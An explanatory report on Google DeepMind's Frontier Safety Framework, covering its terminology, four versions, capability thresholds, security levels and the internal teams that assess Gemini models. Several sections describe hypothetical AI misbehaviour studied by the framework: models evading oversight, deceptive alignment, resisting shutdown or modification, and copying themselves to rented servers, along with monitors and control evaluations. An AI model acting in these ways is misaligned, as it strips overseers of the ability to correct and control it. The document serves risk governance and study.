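# Google DeepMind's frontier safety teams and how they run the Frontier Safety Framework

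## What the Frontier Safety Framework is and the terms it uses

The Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) is Google DeepMind's policy for checking its most capable AI models for abilities that could contribute to severe harm. The company decides in advance which abilities would be concerning, tests new models for them, and bases each model's protections on the results. The current edition, version 3.1, is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a 20-page document dated 17 April 2026. It was still the newest edition that September, when Rijo (2026) covered it in *Google raises security to level 2+* for the marketing news site PPC Land.

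Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, the deep-learning team in its research division. Google DeepMind builds Gemini, a family of large language models that also take in images, audio and video. Gemini runs in Google's chatbot of the same name, in Google Search, and in software that other companies build on it. The FSF applies to the most advanced Gemini models, which Google calls frontier models. Google defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose reasoning and ability to act on its own come near or exceed those of other Google models. It counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run.

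The Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) covers four domains. Three concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats, help with cyber attacks, and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. The fourth combines machine learning research and development (ML R&D), the work of making AI systems more capable, with misalignment, which is a model's pursuit of ends its developers did not intend. Google groups these two because either could weaken society's ability to manage the risks of AI in general. Most of the harm an AI product can do falls outside the framework. Google's general AI Principles and ordinary safety work cover problems such as a chatbot insulting its users or inventing a court case.

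### Why a company names dangers before they appear

Developers train a language model on a large body of text and other data, rather than programming its skills one at a time, and then find out what it can do. Training that makes a model better at repairing software tends to make it better at breaking software too. A company that waited for evidence of harm would learn about a dangerous ability only after its customers had it.

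A frontier safety framework is meant to address this in advance with a conditional plan: if a model can do X, then protection Y has to be in place. Several AI companies have published one. METR (2025), a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, compared these policies and looked for shared components, including thresholds at which an ability would pose severe risk, security for the model's files, limits on what users can get the model to do, and conditions under which the company would halt a release.

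Google's list of the framework's components has barely changed since the first edition. Google DeepMind (2024) committed to identifying the ability levels that raise the risk, detecting when a model reaches them, preparing protections in advance, and involving outsiders where appropriate. In version 3.1, Google extends detection to a model's whole life, before and after release, and involves outsiders where this is "required or appropriate".

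### The terms, in one example

In version 3.1, Google describes a five-step process in which its staff identify a risk, assess how great it would be if the model had no protections, apply protections, assess the remaining risk, and decide whether to accept it. Nearly all the FSF's terms belong to one of these steps, and a hypothetical example shows how they fit together. In this example, Google has trained a new Gemini model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and a criminal of modest skill wants to use it to shut down the computers of every hospital in a region and demand a ransom.

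A *capability threshold* is a level of capability that Google sets before it knows whether any model has reached it. To set one, Google starts from the harm and works backwards. In the attack on the hospitals, the criminal must find a way into a network, spread from machine to machine, disable the backups and lock the files. Google identifies the minimum capabilities a model would need for a path like this to end in severe harm, and that minimum becomes a Critical Capability Level (CCL). The definition assumes that there are no safeguards, so saying that a model is at a CCL means that it could be dangerous without them, not that the product on sale is dangerous.

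Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL to warn staff that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. In April 2026 it also added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe. Google has set TCLs for CBRN and for ML R&D and misalignment, but not for cyber attacks, so only the CCL matters in the hospital case.

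A *dangerous-capability evaluation* is a test of whether a model can do something harmful, or a safe stand-in for it. For example, testers might build a copy of a hospital's network on isolated machines, leave known flaws in it, and record how far the model gets. Google calls its tests of this kind early warning evaluations because they are meant to show how close a model is to a threshold, and it regards them as the most direct evidence of this. Staff use the results in a critical capability assessment, which is the full judgement of a model against the CCLs and TCLs. They may also consider outside tests and reports of what happened after earlier releases. Google makes this assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, though it may skip it for a small, low-risk release to trusted testers.

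The model's test result depends a great deal on *elicitation*, the effort to bring out the most that a model can do through tools, prompting and computing time. If testers ask the model once, in a chat window, to break into the copied network, it may fail. The same model may succeed if they give it a command line, somewhere to keep notes, a program that splits the job into steps, and fifty attempts. Attackers will make the same effort, and some may try harder than the company did. A poor score after weak elicitation means little, since the testers can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or they failed to find it. In 2024, Google DeepMind listed elicitation among the problems it still had to work on, so as not to underestimate its own models.

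Google takes a different approach to ML R&D because it does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into speeding up AI research than it does. So besides running tests, it may look at how much its own research has sped up.

A model that breaks into the copied network may still add little danger if the criminal could have succeeded without it. *Uplift* is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. In an invented example, if 2 in 100 such criminals would succeed using search engines, manuals and ordinary tools, and 10 in 100 would succeed with the model's help, the uplift is 8 in 100. The additional expected harm is the uplift multiplied by the number of criminals who would try and the damage from one successful attack. Google uses this quantity to frame its misuse thresholds.

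Google measures uplift against a world with no generative AI, so a rival's chatbot that already offers the same help does not make the uplift smaller. Google can consider the rival's chatbot later, when it judges how much extra risk releasing its own model would bring.

A *mitigation* is a measure that lowers the risk, and Google divides mitigations into security and deployment. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards. Deployment mitigations control what people can get from the model while Google runs it. In the hospital case, Google could train the model to refuse to write the intrusion code, scan conversations for signs of an attack, close the criminal's account, verify users' identities, and pay outsiders who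 report ways around the safeguards.

The breadth of a release also matters. Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model that Google introduced on 30 September 2026, can find and fix software flaws on its own. The Indian Express reported in *What is Gemini 4 Argon* that Google gave the model first to a set of trusted cyber defenders and planned to widen access later.

The threat can also come from the model itself, with no criminal involved. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) gives the example of a misaligned model that interferes with its operators' attempts to direct it, modify it or shut it down. Such a model could do damage even if only Google's employees used it. For ML R&D and misalignment, Google therefore extends its deployment mitigations to what it calls high-risk internal deployments, in which employees use a model for work such as automating AI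 research or building the company's security systems.

The risk that remains after all this is called the residual risk. If the model has reached a CCL, Google adds a *safety case* to its assessment of the residual risk. This is a written argument, open to assessment, that the severe risks tied to that CCL have been reduced to an acceptable level. In the hospital example, a safety case might make three claims. The criminal cannot steal the weights, because the security team has kept out hired attackers with better resources than his. He cannot get the help he needs from the product, because the model refuses nearly all such requests and testers who spent weeks trying to trick it rarely succeeded. If he does find a trick that works, monitoring will catch him before he can finish the attack. A reviewer can check the evidence for each claim and see how much of the argument still holds if one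 fails. Google releases the model only after an internal governance body has found the residual risk acceptable.

A *model card* is a short public document in which a company describes a model and summarises its safety tests. The head of security at one of the hospitals could check it to see whether Google thinks the new model has reached the cyber CCL. Some models also get a much longer report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, puts Argon's model card at 14 pages and its safety report at 217. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a cybersecurity chapter with separate headings for threat models, the CCL assessment, elicitation, outside testing and conclusions.

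### What companies promised at Seoul

Google published the first FSF on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to publish similar frameworks. The commitments, set out in the two governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are voluntary. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for that document.

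Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model or system would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It also agreed to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of situations it would find intolerable, check whether a model had breached the thresholds, and monitor how close a model was to doing so. If mitigations could not keep the risk below the thresholds, the company committed in the extreme case "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories could define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, or the setting in which the model is used. Google bases its policy mainly on capabilities.

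The companies promised to show how they had met their commitments by publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. They also promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" and to provide "public transparency on the implementation" of the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. In those cases, they should still share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments. The companies agreed to assess risks before deploying a model, but the commitments set no deadline for the public report on it, which is relevant to the later dispute over Google's late safety reports.

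### The four versions and the models of their time

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented version 1.0 as an approach to future risks beyond those posed by the models of the time. Google DeepMind called it a pilot and aimed to have it working by early 2025. Version 2.0 came out on 4 February 2025, the week before the Paris summit (Semafor, *Google releases new AI safety framework*, 2025). Version 3.0 followed in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026. The thresholds changed across these versions.

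| FSF version | Published | Main Gemini releases before the next version |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | Gemini 1.0 (December 2023), Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) |
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (limited access 30 September 2026, general release 13 October 2026) |

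The months given for the older models are when each first appeared publicly, often as a preview or an experimental version. Google had planned to release a Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026 but moved on to Gemini 4 instead, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. The date for Argon's general release comes from Kavukcuoglu's post *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) on Google's blog.

Soon after Argon, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). It released Gemini 4 Neon eight days later. Neon replaces both Argon and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

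## The teams that run the assessments

A small research team at Google DeepMind led work on the first Frontier Safety Framework and did much of the early testing itself. The work has since spread to many other teams at Google, and several people who led it have changed jobs. The table lists the main groups and the date of the latest public evidence for each.

| Group | Part in the work | Latest evidence |
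|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), led by Rohin Shah | Researches extreme risks and helps update the framework | July 2026 |
| Frontier Safety, inside ASAT | Assesses the risks of new models, together with other teams | July 2026 |
| Gemini Safety | Trains current Gemini models to behave safely | December 2025 |
| Allan Dafoe's group | Works on strategy and governance for advanced AI | Undated |
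| Security teams | Protect the model weights and help monitor AI agents inside Google | July 2026 |
| Responsibility teams | Test for everyday harms before a launch | December 2025 |

### Rohin Shah's team

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work, and alignment means preventing misalignment. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes ASAT as the company's main team for technical work on AI's existential risks. Much of its work is research rather than testing. For example, its members study how to read a model's internal workings and how people could supervise models with more knowledge than they have.

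The testing developed in Frontier Safety, a part of the team. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) described its job as working on the framework, "including developing and running dangerous capability evaluations". At that stage, one small group helped write the thresholds, built the tests and ran them.

Frontier Safety later split into three. In December 2025 g-leech (2025), an outside writer on the code-sharing site GitHub, listed the parts as risk assessment, mitigations and loss of control. The page *Google Deepmind*, from an outside survey of AI safety research, gives the same division in almost the same words, so the two probably count as one source. Google's own job ads confirm two of the three parts:

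- **Risk assessment.** In the undated ad *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*, Google DeepMind describes a team that measures what frontier models can do and what they tend to do, and then checks whether the mitigations are enough. It also looks for new ways in which a model could cause a catastrophe. The most useful specialist knowledge for the job, according to the ad, is in ML R&D and loss of control.
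- **Loss of control.** This team's core task is to help Google prepare to use AI systems internally that may be misaligned, as Google puts it in an ad for a research engineer. Google was still recruiting for it on 15 June 2026, in *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind*.
- **Mitigations.** Only the outside accounts describe this team. They give its work as banning accounts, training models to refuse harmful requests, and making models harder to trick.

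g-leech lists Frontier Safety beside ASAT, whereas Google's ads put it inside, and the ads are the better evidence.

The labels had changed again by July 2026. Shah and Farquhar use the heading "Risk Assessment & Mitigations" for Frontier Safety and report the work on controlling misaligned models under "Agent Control & Monitorability". Google's job ad from the same month, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), lists "agent control" among the areas with vacancies and does not mention "loss of control". "Agent control" could be a new name for the same team, but Google has not explained the change.

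The bigger change since 2024 is that Frontier Safety now involves, in Shah and Farquhar's words, "a huge number of teams across Google". In their example, the risk assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, ASAT supplied the tests of whether the model could understand its own situation and act without its overseers noticing. It also supplied the research behind the analysis of how readable the model's written reasoning is. Partner teams produced the methods for assessing the risks of cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. Google's single published verdict on a model therefore draws on several groups with different expertise, and ASAT may not have designed a given test.

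Mitigations require even more people. ASAT helped develop probes, which are small detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse while it answers. Shah and Farquhar say probes are complex to add to a live product because they involve many parts of the systems that run Gemini. They credit the framework with getting Google to start such work well before it was needed.

### Dragan, Dafoe and the teams outside ASAT

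In 2024 ASAT was part of a larger AI Safety and Alignment organisation led by Anca Dragan. The organisation also included Gemini Safety, which handled safety training for the then-current models, and Voices of All in Alignment, which worked on how a model should serve people with different values.

Dragan's job has since grown. In an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, recorded on 4 December 2025, Shah said that Dragan had started as head of safety, had become co-lead of Gemini post-training, and was still his manager. Post-training turns a raw language model into a usable assistant and shapes much of how the model behaves, including what it refuses to do.

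Allan Dafoe, by contrast, seems no longer to oversee the testing. In a July 2024 biography in *Select Recorded Talks*, he gave his title as Director of Frontier Safety and Governance and said that he oversaw dangerous-capability evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation protocols. He was also on ASAT's leadership team, along with Dragan, Shah and Dave Orr. GovAI, a research centre he founded, now gives his title as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance, without the word "safety", and in July 2026 Shah and Farquhar treated Frontier Safety as part of ASAT's work. A change of title is weak evidence, though, and some institutional pages still give the old one.

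The governance work may also have its own senior executive. Tom Lue, a former general counsel of DeepMind, is now its Vice President of Frontier AI Global Affairs. He oversees the legal, public policy, and "frontier AI safety & governance" teams, according to Stanford's *Tom Lue*. The name of that last team closely matches Dafoe's old title. If it includes Dafoe's group, the people who shape the policy answer to Lue, while the people who run many of the tests answer to an executive in charge of training.

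Security staff protect the model weights and also work on the risk from the models themselves. Shah and Farquhar say that ASAT and Google's security teams built systems to monitor AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and added these systems to agents that Google uses internally. It makes sense to involve security teams because they already watch for employees who have turned against the company, and a misaligned agent with a Google employee's permissions is in some ways similar.

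The responsibility teams deal with harms that mostly fall outside the framework. Shah said that before any launch, Google tests, for example, whether the model will help someone write a suicide note and whether it will incite violence. If the results are bad enough, he said, Google won't launch the model. These tests measure what a model is inclined to do when asked, whereas the framework's evaluations mostly measure what it is able to do, so a model could pass one kind and do badly on the other.

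These groups worked together on version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025. In the acknowledgements, Google credits Lewis Ho, Celine Smith, Claudia van der Salm, Joslyn Barnhart and Shah with developing it. They worked under nine leaders, including Dragan, Dafoe, Lue, Four Flynn, Helen King and Demis Hassabis, who was then Google DeepMind's chief executive. Another 33 people made substantial contributions. Google also thanks seven outside organisations for their input, including METR, the UK AI Safety Institute and GovAI. GovAI is less separate from Google than the others, because it lists Dafoe and Barnhart as affiliates.

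The list is good evidence that the company's top leaders supported the policy and that ASAT did not write it alone. It gives little information about who judges a particular model, and several of those leaders have since moved.

### How many people do this work

In August 2024 Shah said that the alignment and frontier safety teams together could reasonably be counted as having anywhere from 30 to 50 people, depending on where one drew the boundaries. He left out people working on present-day safety and on resistance to attacks. Shah and colleagues reported that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. At those rates, it had roughly 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023 and almost doubled in under two years.

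There is no newer public headcount, only indirect evidence. In his February 2025 post *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, Shah called people "by far our biggest resource bottleneck". He guessed that adding a given percentage of staff would do about ten times as much good as adding the same percentage of computing power. He also thought that Anthropic, a rival AI company, probably had a substantially larger safety team. Ten months later, Google DeepMind was hiring fewer safety staff than Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview. By July 2026, ASAT was recruiting again in every area of its work.

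Even a current headcount for ASAT would not show how many people assess Gemini. Some of ASAT's staff work on problems that may not matter for years, and many people who now contribute to the assessments work elsewhere in Google.

### How far the assessors are from the developers

The team that assesses risk is separate from the people who train Gemini, but they work closely together and have moved closer since 2024.

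The clearest case is Dragan, who co-leads a main stage of Gemini's training and manages the head of the team that assesses it. At a less senior level, Google DeepMind says in an ad for a Gemini Safety researcher that the role "partners closely" with both the AGI safety team and the post-training organisation. Another ad is for an AI safety programme manager in a team called Post-Training & Alignment, who coordinates model training, the systems for running evaluations, and ASAT's research.

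ASAT itself has also begun to change the models. It used to avoid Gemini's daily problems because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Its leaders now think current models may be similar enough to the ones they worry about for the lessons to carry over. A newer part of the team, Deep Alignment, therefore works with the Gemini teams to get its methods into the released models. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, expect ASAT to devote a growing share of its effort to putting its research into practice.

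This is probably good for Gemini, but it makes the assessments harder to call independent. One part of ASAT helps align a model or build a safeguard, and another part judges whether the model is dangerous and whether the safeguard is enough. This can matter even when everyone acts in good faith, because people who have spent months on a detector know its strengths well and may be slow to imagine the attack that gets past it.

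One protection is to keep test sets from the people who develop the model, as Google does. If developers had the questions, they could train the model on them, deliberately or by accident. In a test of dangerous knowledge, the model might then learn to refuse those questions while still answering similar ones from an attacker, so its score would fall even though it was still dangerous. Shah raised a related risk in the interview, saying that his team has to build good evaluations for its safeguards without overfitting to them, or tuning the safeguards until they do well on the tests and little else.

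Hidden questions make a score more trustworthy, but someone still has to decide whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the ability, whether a borderline result reaches a threshold, and whether there is time for another round. Those judgements depend more than the score does on the assessors' place in the company.

### Safety work among a hundred constraints

Shah began his account of that place with how hard Gemini is to build. Google has to produce one set of weights, run by one set of systems, that meets perhaps a hundred demands at once, such as following instructions, behaving safely, answering quickly and speaking many languages. A change meant to improve one can make others worse in ways nobody predicted. As a result, Shah said, the company can make only a few safety improvements at a time, even though it cares about safety and many more are possible.

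He therefore advises outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile. If they want a change, they should explain exactly what the company needs to do and show that it won't hurt anything else the company cares about. He said his own team's main difficulty is now getting things done inside a complicated product rather than working out what to do, so it needs software engineers more than it used to.

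If a worrying assessment result calls for retraining the model, that fix has to compete with every other improvement that someone wants to make. Filters outside the model are much easier to change, and Shah said that Google mostly relies on such tools when it finds a safety problem in a model already in use. But he added that filters can't solve everything.

Launch dates add to the pressure. A company wants to release a new model as soon as it can, so requiring tests before launch favors tests that are quick to run. Shah said his team can push back and ask for more time, within limits, and "probably could do better" with more. He would rather rely on a safety margin. If abilities improve fairly smoothly and the alarm is set well below the dangerous level, Google can learn enough from a test of the previous model or one run a month earlier. He made an exception for a model's inclinations,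 which small changes in post-training could alter a lot between versions.

The argument for a margin is reasonable as long as progress stays smooth and the margin is wide enough, but the same people have to judge both conditions under the same schedule.

Wiblin also asked Shah the question that listeners had sent in most often, which was whether his team could veto the training or release of a model. Shah said that the team's role was advisory. If he thinks something is wrong, he tells Dragan, and if she agrees, she raises it one level higher and recommends against the launch. If Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, disagrees with the team, Pichai's decision stands. Shah did not say in that answer what happens when Dragan disagrees with him. He might also be able to escalate concerns through Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, since Legg was ASAT's executive sponsor in early 2025 and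 leads the AGI Safety Council.

Shah objected to the premise of the question. He said a veto makes sense if the safety team and the company are adversaries, which he thinks is an unhealthy way to run a company. He sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information. His view has some merit. Assessors need unreleased models, details of how they were trained, and help from busy engineers, and they are more likely to get these as colleagues than as inspectors. It also helps that Dragan co-leads post-training, because a warning from her is harder to dismiss as coming from someone who doesn't understand the consequences of a delay.

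It also means the warning has to pass through someone with a stake in the launch. Dragan may be willing to delay her own model, and nothing public suggests otherwise, but outsiders can't check. Little is public about how often the team has advised against a launch or what happened next. Most of the evidence for the company's good intentions comes from its own employees, some of it in recruiting posts. Shah's 2025 post is fairly candid, though. He conceded that not everyone with a say at Google takes AGI safety seriously, and that more urgent business sometimes pushes it aside. He thought this was obviously true to some degree, and that the open question was how much damage it did.

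Shah does not think insiders are enough. When Wiblin asked what people who don't trust the company should want, Shah recommended outside auditors with reasonable access, who would publish redacted findings. They could develop detailed knowledge without the same biases as insiders. He has much less faith in written promises, because research changes and a company can usually get out of them. Wiblin suggested that this came down to having wise, well-motivated people in the right positions. Shah mostly agreed, adding that those people could also be outside the company.

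On that view, it matters a great deal who holds the senior posts. In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and oversight of Gemini's development, and reports to Pichai, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026).

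Kavukcuoglu took over at a time of commercial pressure. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and Pichai told staff that Google had to "accelerate all this work", as reported in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Some employees saw the change as a further loss of influence for the once-independent unit, since Kavukcuoglu did not get the title of chief executive. None of this shows that the assessments became weaker. ASAT last described itself the month before he took over, and it is unclear whether the reporting lines beneath him have changed since.

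## The capability thresholds and how four versions changed them

The more precisely Google words its thresholds, the less room assessors have for judgement. Google has rewritten the thresholds three times since May 2024. It has extended the framework to new dangers and asked for stronger security, but it has also removed the few numbers in the thresholds that an outsider could have tried to check.

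### From a path to harm to a threshold

Google sets a Critical Capability Level (CCL) by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then determining the minimum capabilities a model would need for each. The reasoning is easiest to follow in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), which explains each threshold separately.

One obstacle to biological attacks today is that most non-experts don't know which biological threats could do great harm, or how to obtain and misuse them. A model that supplied this knowledge would remove that obstacle, so the company set one CCL at the point where a model could significantly enable a non-expert to develop a known threat. Experts are less likely to need that help, but the company worried that a model might help them enhance one of the very few agents that could do exceptional harm. It therefore set another CCL at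 the point where a model could enable someone with at least a PhD to develop a new threat.

A threshold made this way covers only the paths that somebody has thought of. Google says that it keeps looking for further domains.

Google also seems to have changed the purpose of a CCL from an early, cautious marker to one for the gravest cases. In version 2.0, it said that it had chosen its CCLs "to be conservative" and that it was unclear how far they would translate into real harm. It left that remark out of version 3.0. Flynn and colleagues said at the time that they had "sharpened" the definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance.

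### The thresholds in version 3.1

Google defines five CCLs and two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) in version 3.1. The security levels in the table are the minimum that Google recommends for any company whose model reaches the threshold.

| Domain | Threshold | What the model can do, or has done | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | CBRN uplift TCL | Gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift for a material risk of attacks that do "significant but not severe harm" | None stated |
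| CBRN | CBRN uplift level 1 (CCL) | Gives people with low to medium resources uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale" | 2+ |
| Cyber | Cyber uplift level 1 (CCL) | Gives enough uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation level 1 (CCL, exploratory) | Can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, so that additional expected harm at severe scale is a reasonable result | 2+ |
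| ML R&D and misalignment | Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL | Understands its setting and evades basic oversight well enough that, without more mitigations, Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | None stated |
| ML R&D and misalignment | ML R&D acceleration level 1 (CCL) | Has sped up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | 3 |
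| ML R&D and misalignment | ML R&D automation level 1 (CCL) | Can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" who improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | 4, if the whole field adopts it |

Both CBRN thresholds concern the same attackers and the same reference scenarios, so they differ in little except the size of the harm. Google doesn't quantify "severe" or "significant", and it doesn't describe the scenarios in the framework. Google's change log refers to CBRN TCLs in the plural, but Rijo noticed that the document defines only one.

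The stealth TCL concerns a model that could evade its overseers, while the two research CCLs concern a model that speeds up or takes over AI research. A model could in principle do either without the other, so the TCL is not a lower level of the CCLs.

The automation CCL is also ambiguous. If "any team" means at least one team, a model that could replace a single small group would reach the threshold. If it means every team, the model would have to be able to replace all of Google's AI capabilities researchers. In earlier versions, Google described automating the whole research pipeline, which suggests that it means every team.

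### What the security levels ask for

The levels come from RAND, an American research institute, whose five-step scale ranks the protection of model weights by the kind of attacker it should defeat. Level 2 should stop most professional hackers looking for an easy target. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and level 4 should stop the routine operations of the most capable states. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its list of concrete measures, which RAND offered as information rather than a standard. Two companies could therefore both claim level 2 with different controls.

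Google created "Security Level 2+" by adding measures to RAND's level 2 against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google's examples are a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks on staff with sensitive access, reviews of training data for signs of tampering, and a round-the-clock response to intruders. It also suggests mock attacks that imitate advanced hacking groups. RAND assigns much of this threat to level 3, so Google is preparing for some level 3 attackers without claiming to meet level 3.

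In version 3.0, Google recommended Security Level 2 for the three misuse CCLs. Version 3.1 raised all three to Security Level 2+ but left the stated reasons almost unchanged, and those are mostly reasons why security need not be higher. Google argues that the people who would gain most from help with weapons are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal a model, that automated defences may limit the harm from a stolen cyber model, and that manipulation does its harm more slowly and society has ways to defend itself. The only reason Google gives for the increase is the threat from insiders and non-state attackers, which Security Level 2+ is meant to address.

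The two research CCLs call for more protection because a thief could use such a model to build stronger ones. At level 3, the measures may include preventing anyone from accessing the weights alone. At level 4, they may include isolating the weights and strengthening the data centres. Google doesn't promise to adopt level 4 by itself, since it thinks the whole field must adopt it. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls this a collective-action problem because one company's precautions do much less good if a rival's equally capable model leaks.

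Google may also use a lower security level than the framework recommends, and its main example of when it might do so has become looser. In version 2.0, it might adjust a level if the model was much like other widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Since version 3.0, weaker security on similar public models has been enough. One developer's weak security could therefore lower the standard for everyone, although it would also have removed much of the benefit of keeping to that standard.

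### What changed from version to version

Each of the four versions has seven thresholds, but their content has changed a great deal.

| | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 CCL: gains resources and runs copies of itself | None | None | None |
| Biology, later CBRN | 2 CCLs: non-experts with known threats; experts with new ones | 1 CCL: help for low-resourced actors towards a mass-casualty event | 1 CCL: harm at severe scale, by low to medium resourced actors | Same CCL, plus 1 TCL |
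| Cyber | 2 CCLs: automated opportunistic attacks; amateurs carrying out severe attacks | 2 CCLs: far cheaper attacks on weakly defended targets; tenfold cheaper high-impact attacks | 1 CCL: harm at severe scale | Same |
| Manipulation | None | None | 1 exploratory CCL | Same |
| AI research | 2 CCLs: faster progress, e.g. 3x; full automation at a fraction of labour costs | 2 CCLs: faster progress, e.g. 2x; full automation at a competitive cost | 2 CCLs: "substantially" faster progress; automation of any Google team | Same |
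| Misalignment | Possible future addition | 2 CCLs | 2 CCLs, "illustrative only" | 1 TCL |
| Security levels | Own scale of 0 to 4, not matched to CCLs | RAND 2 for CBRN and cyber, 3 and 4 for AI research | Same, with 2 for manipulation | 2+ for misuse, 3 and 4 for AI research |
| If mitigations aren't ready | "Would" pause work or add other protocols | "May" pause work | No such sentence | No such sentence |

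The autonomy CCL in version 1.0 described a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google dropped this CCL in version 2.0 and explained in a footnote that its new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk. For deliberate misuse, Google thought level 2 security was adequate and saw no need for heightened deployment mitigations.

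The misalignment thresholds only partly replace the earlier one on whether a model can copy itself. They concern whether a model understands its situation and can get past oversight, and a model might copy itself to a rented server without being very good at either. Testers can also set up a self-copying task and score it.

Google widened the scope of the weapons domain and loosened its wording. Version 2.0 added chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, which the company had already been testing for outside the framework, and removed the separate CCL for experts. Its single CCL described a fairly concrete outcome, a substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass-casualty event. Since version 3.0, the CCL has covered attackers with low or medium resources and has referred to "severe scale" instead of a mass-casualty event. It isn't clear whether an expert with a good university laboratory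 counts as medium-resourced.

Version 3.0 added a CCL for harmful manipulation. Flynn and colleagues said it built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people, and Google DeepMind (2026) later described it as a way to track models that people could misuse for harmful manipulation. Google calls the CCL exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. Google has not specified in the framework which high-stakes contexts the CCL covers.

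The press paid more attention to another part of that edition. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) led with the danger that a model might stop people from switching it off or modifying it, but Google had weakened the status of its misalignment thresholds in the same edition.

Version 2.0 put those thresholds in their own section on deceptive alignment, which Google defined as AI systems purposefully undermining human control. Google called the section exploratory but gave it two CCLs. A model reached Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that Google couldn't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reached Level 2 if Google still couldn't rule this out while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Google also said developers should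 write safety cases for these risks and run control evaluations, which test whether the safeguards would hold against a model trying to get around them.

In version 3.0, Google kept both CCLs but called the section "illustrative only", removed the passage on control evaluations, and set no conditions for accepting the risk. It moved part of the concern about misalignment to the AI research CCLs. Flynn and colleagues argued that models at those levels would probably be built into AI development, where misaligned behaviour could do more damage.

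Version 3.1 reused the Level 1 definition, almost word for word, as the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. This gave the definition practical force, because Google now says it will periodically assess the misalignment risk from any model that meets it, including the risk from high-risk uses inside the company. But Google also lowered the harm it associates with this ability from severe to significant. It reasons that misalignment risks may begin at this level and may become severe once a model can also accelerate AI research. This reasoning doesn't cover a stealthy model with modest research skills that helps build Google's security systems, a use Google itself counts as high-risk.

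The framework no longer includes Level 2, so no threshold marks the point at which monitoring stops being enough. In the Argon safety report, Google DeepMind groups the stealth and research thresholds under yet another name, "Loss of Control".

### The cyber threshold: from cost to harm

In version 2.0, a model reached the cyber uplift CCL if it reduced the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more". Google measured the reduction against the AI tools of 2024. If an attack on an electricity company would cost $1 million with those tools, a model would have to cut the cost to $100,000 or less to reach the CCL. Such costs are hard to estimate, but two teams that disagreed could run experiments to bring their estimates closer together.

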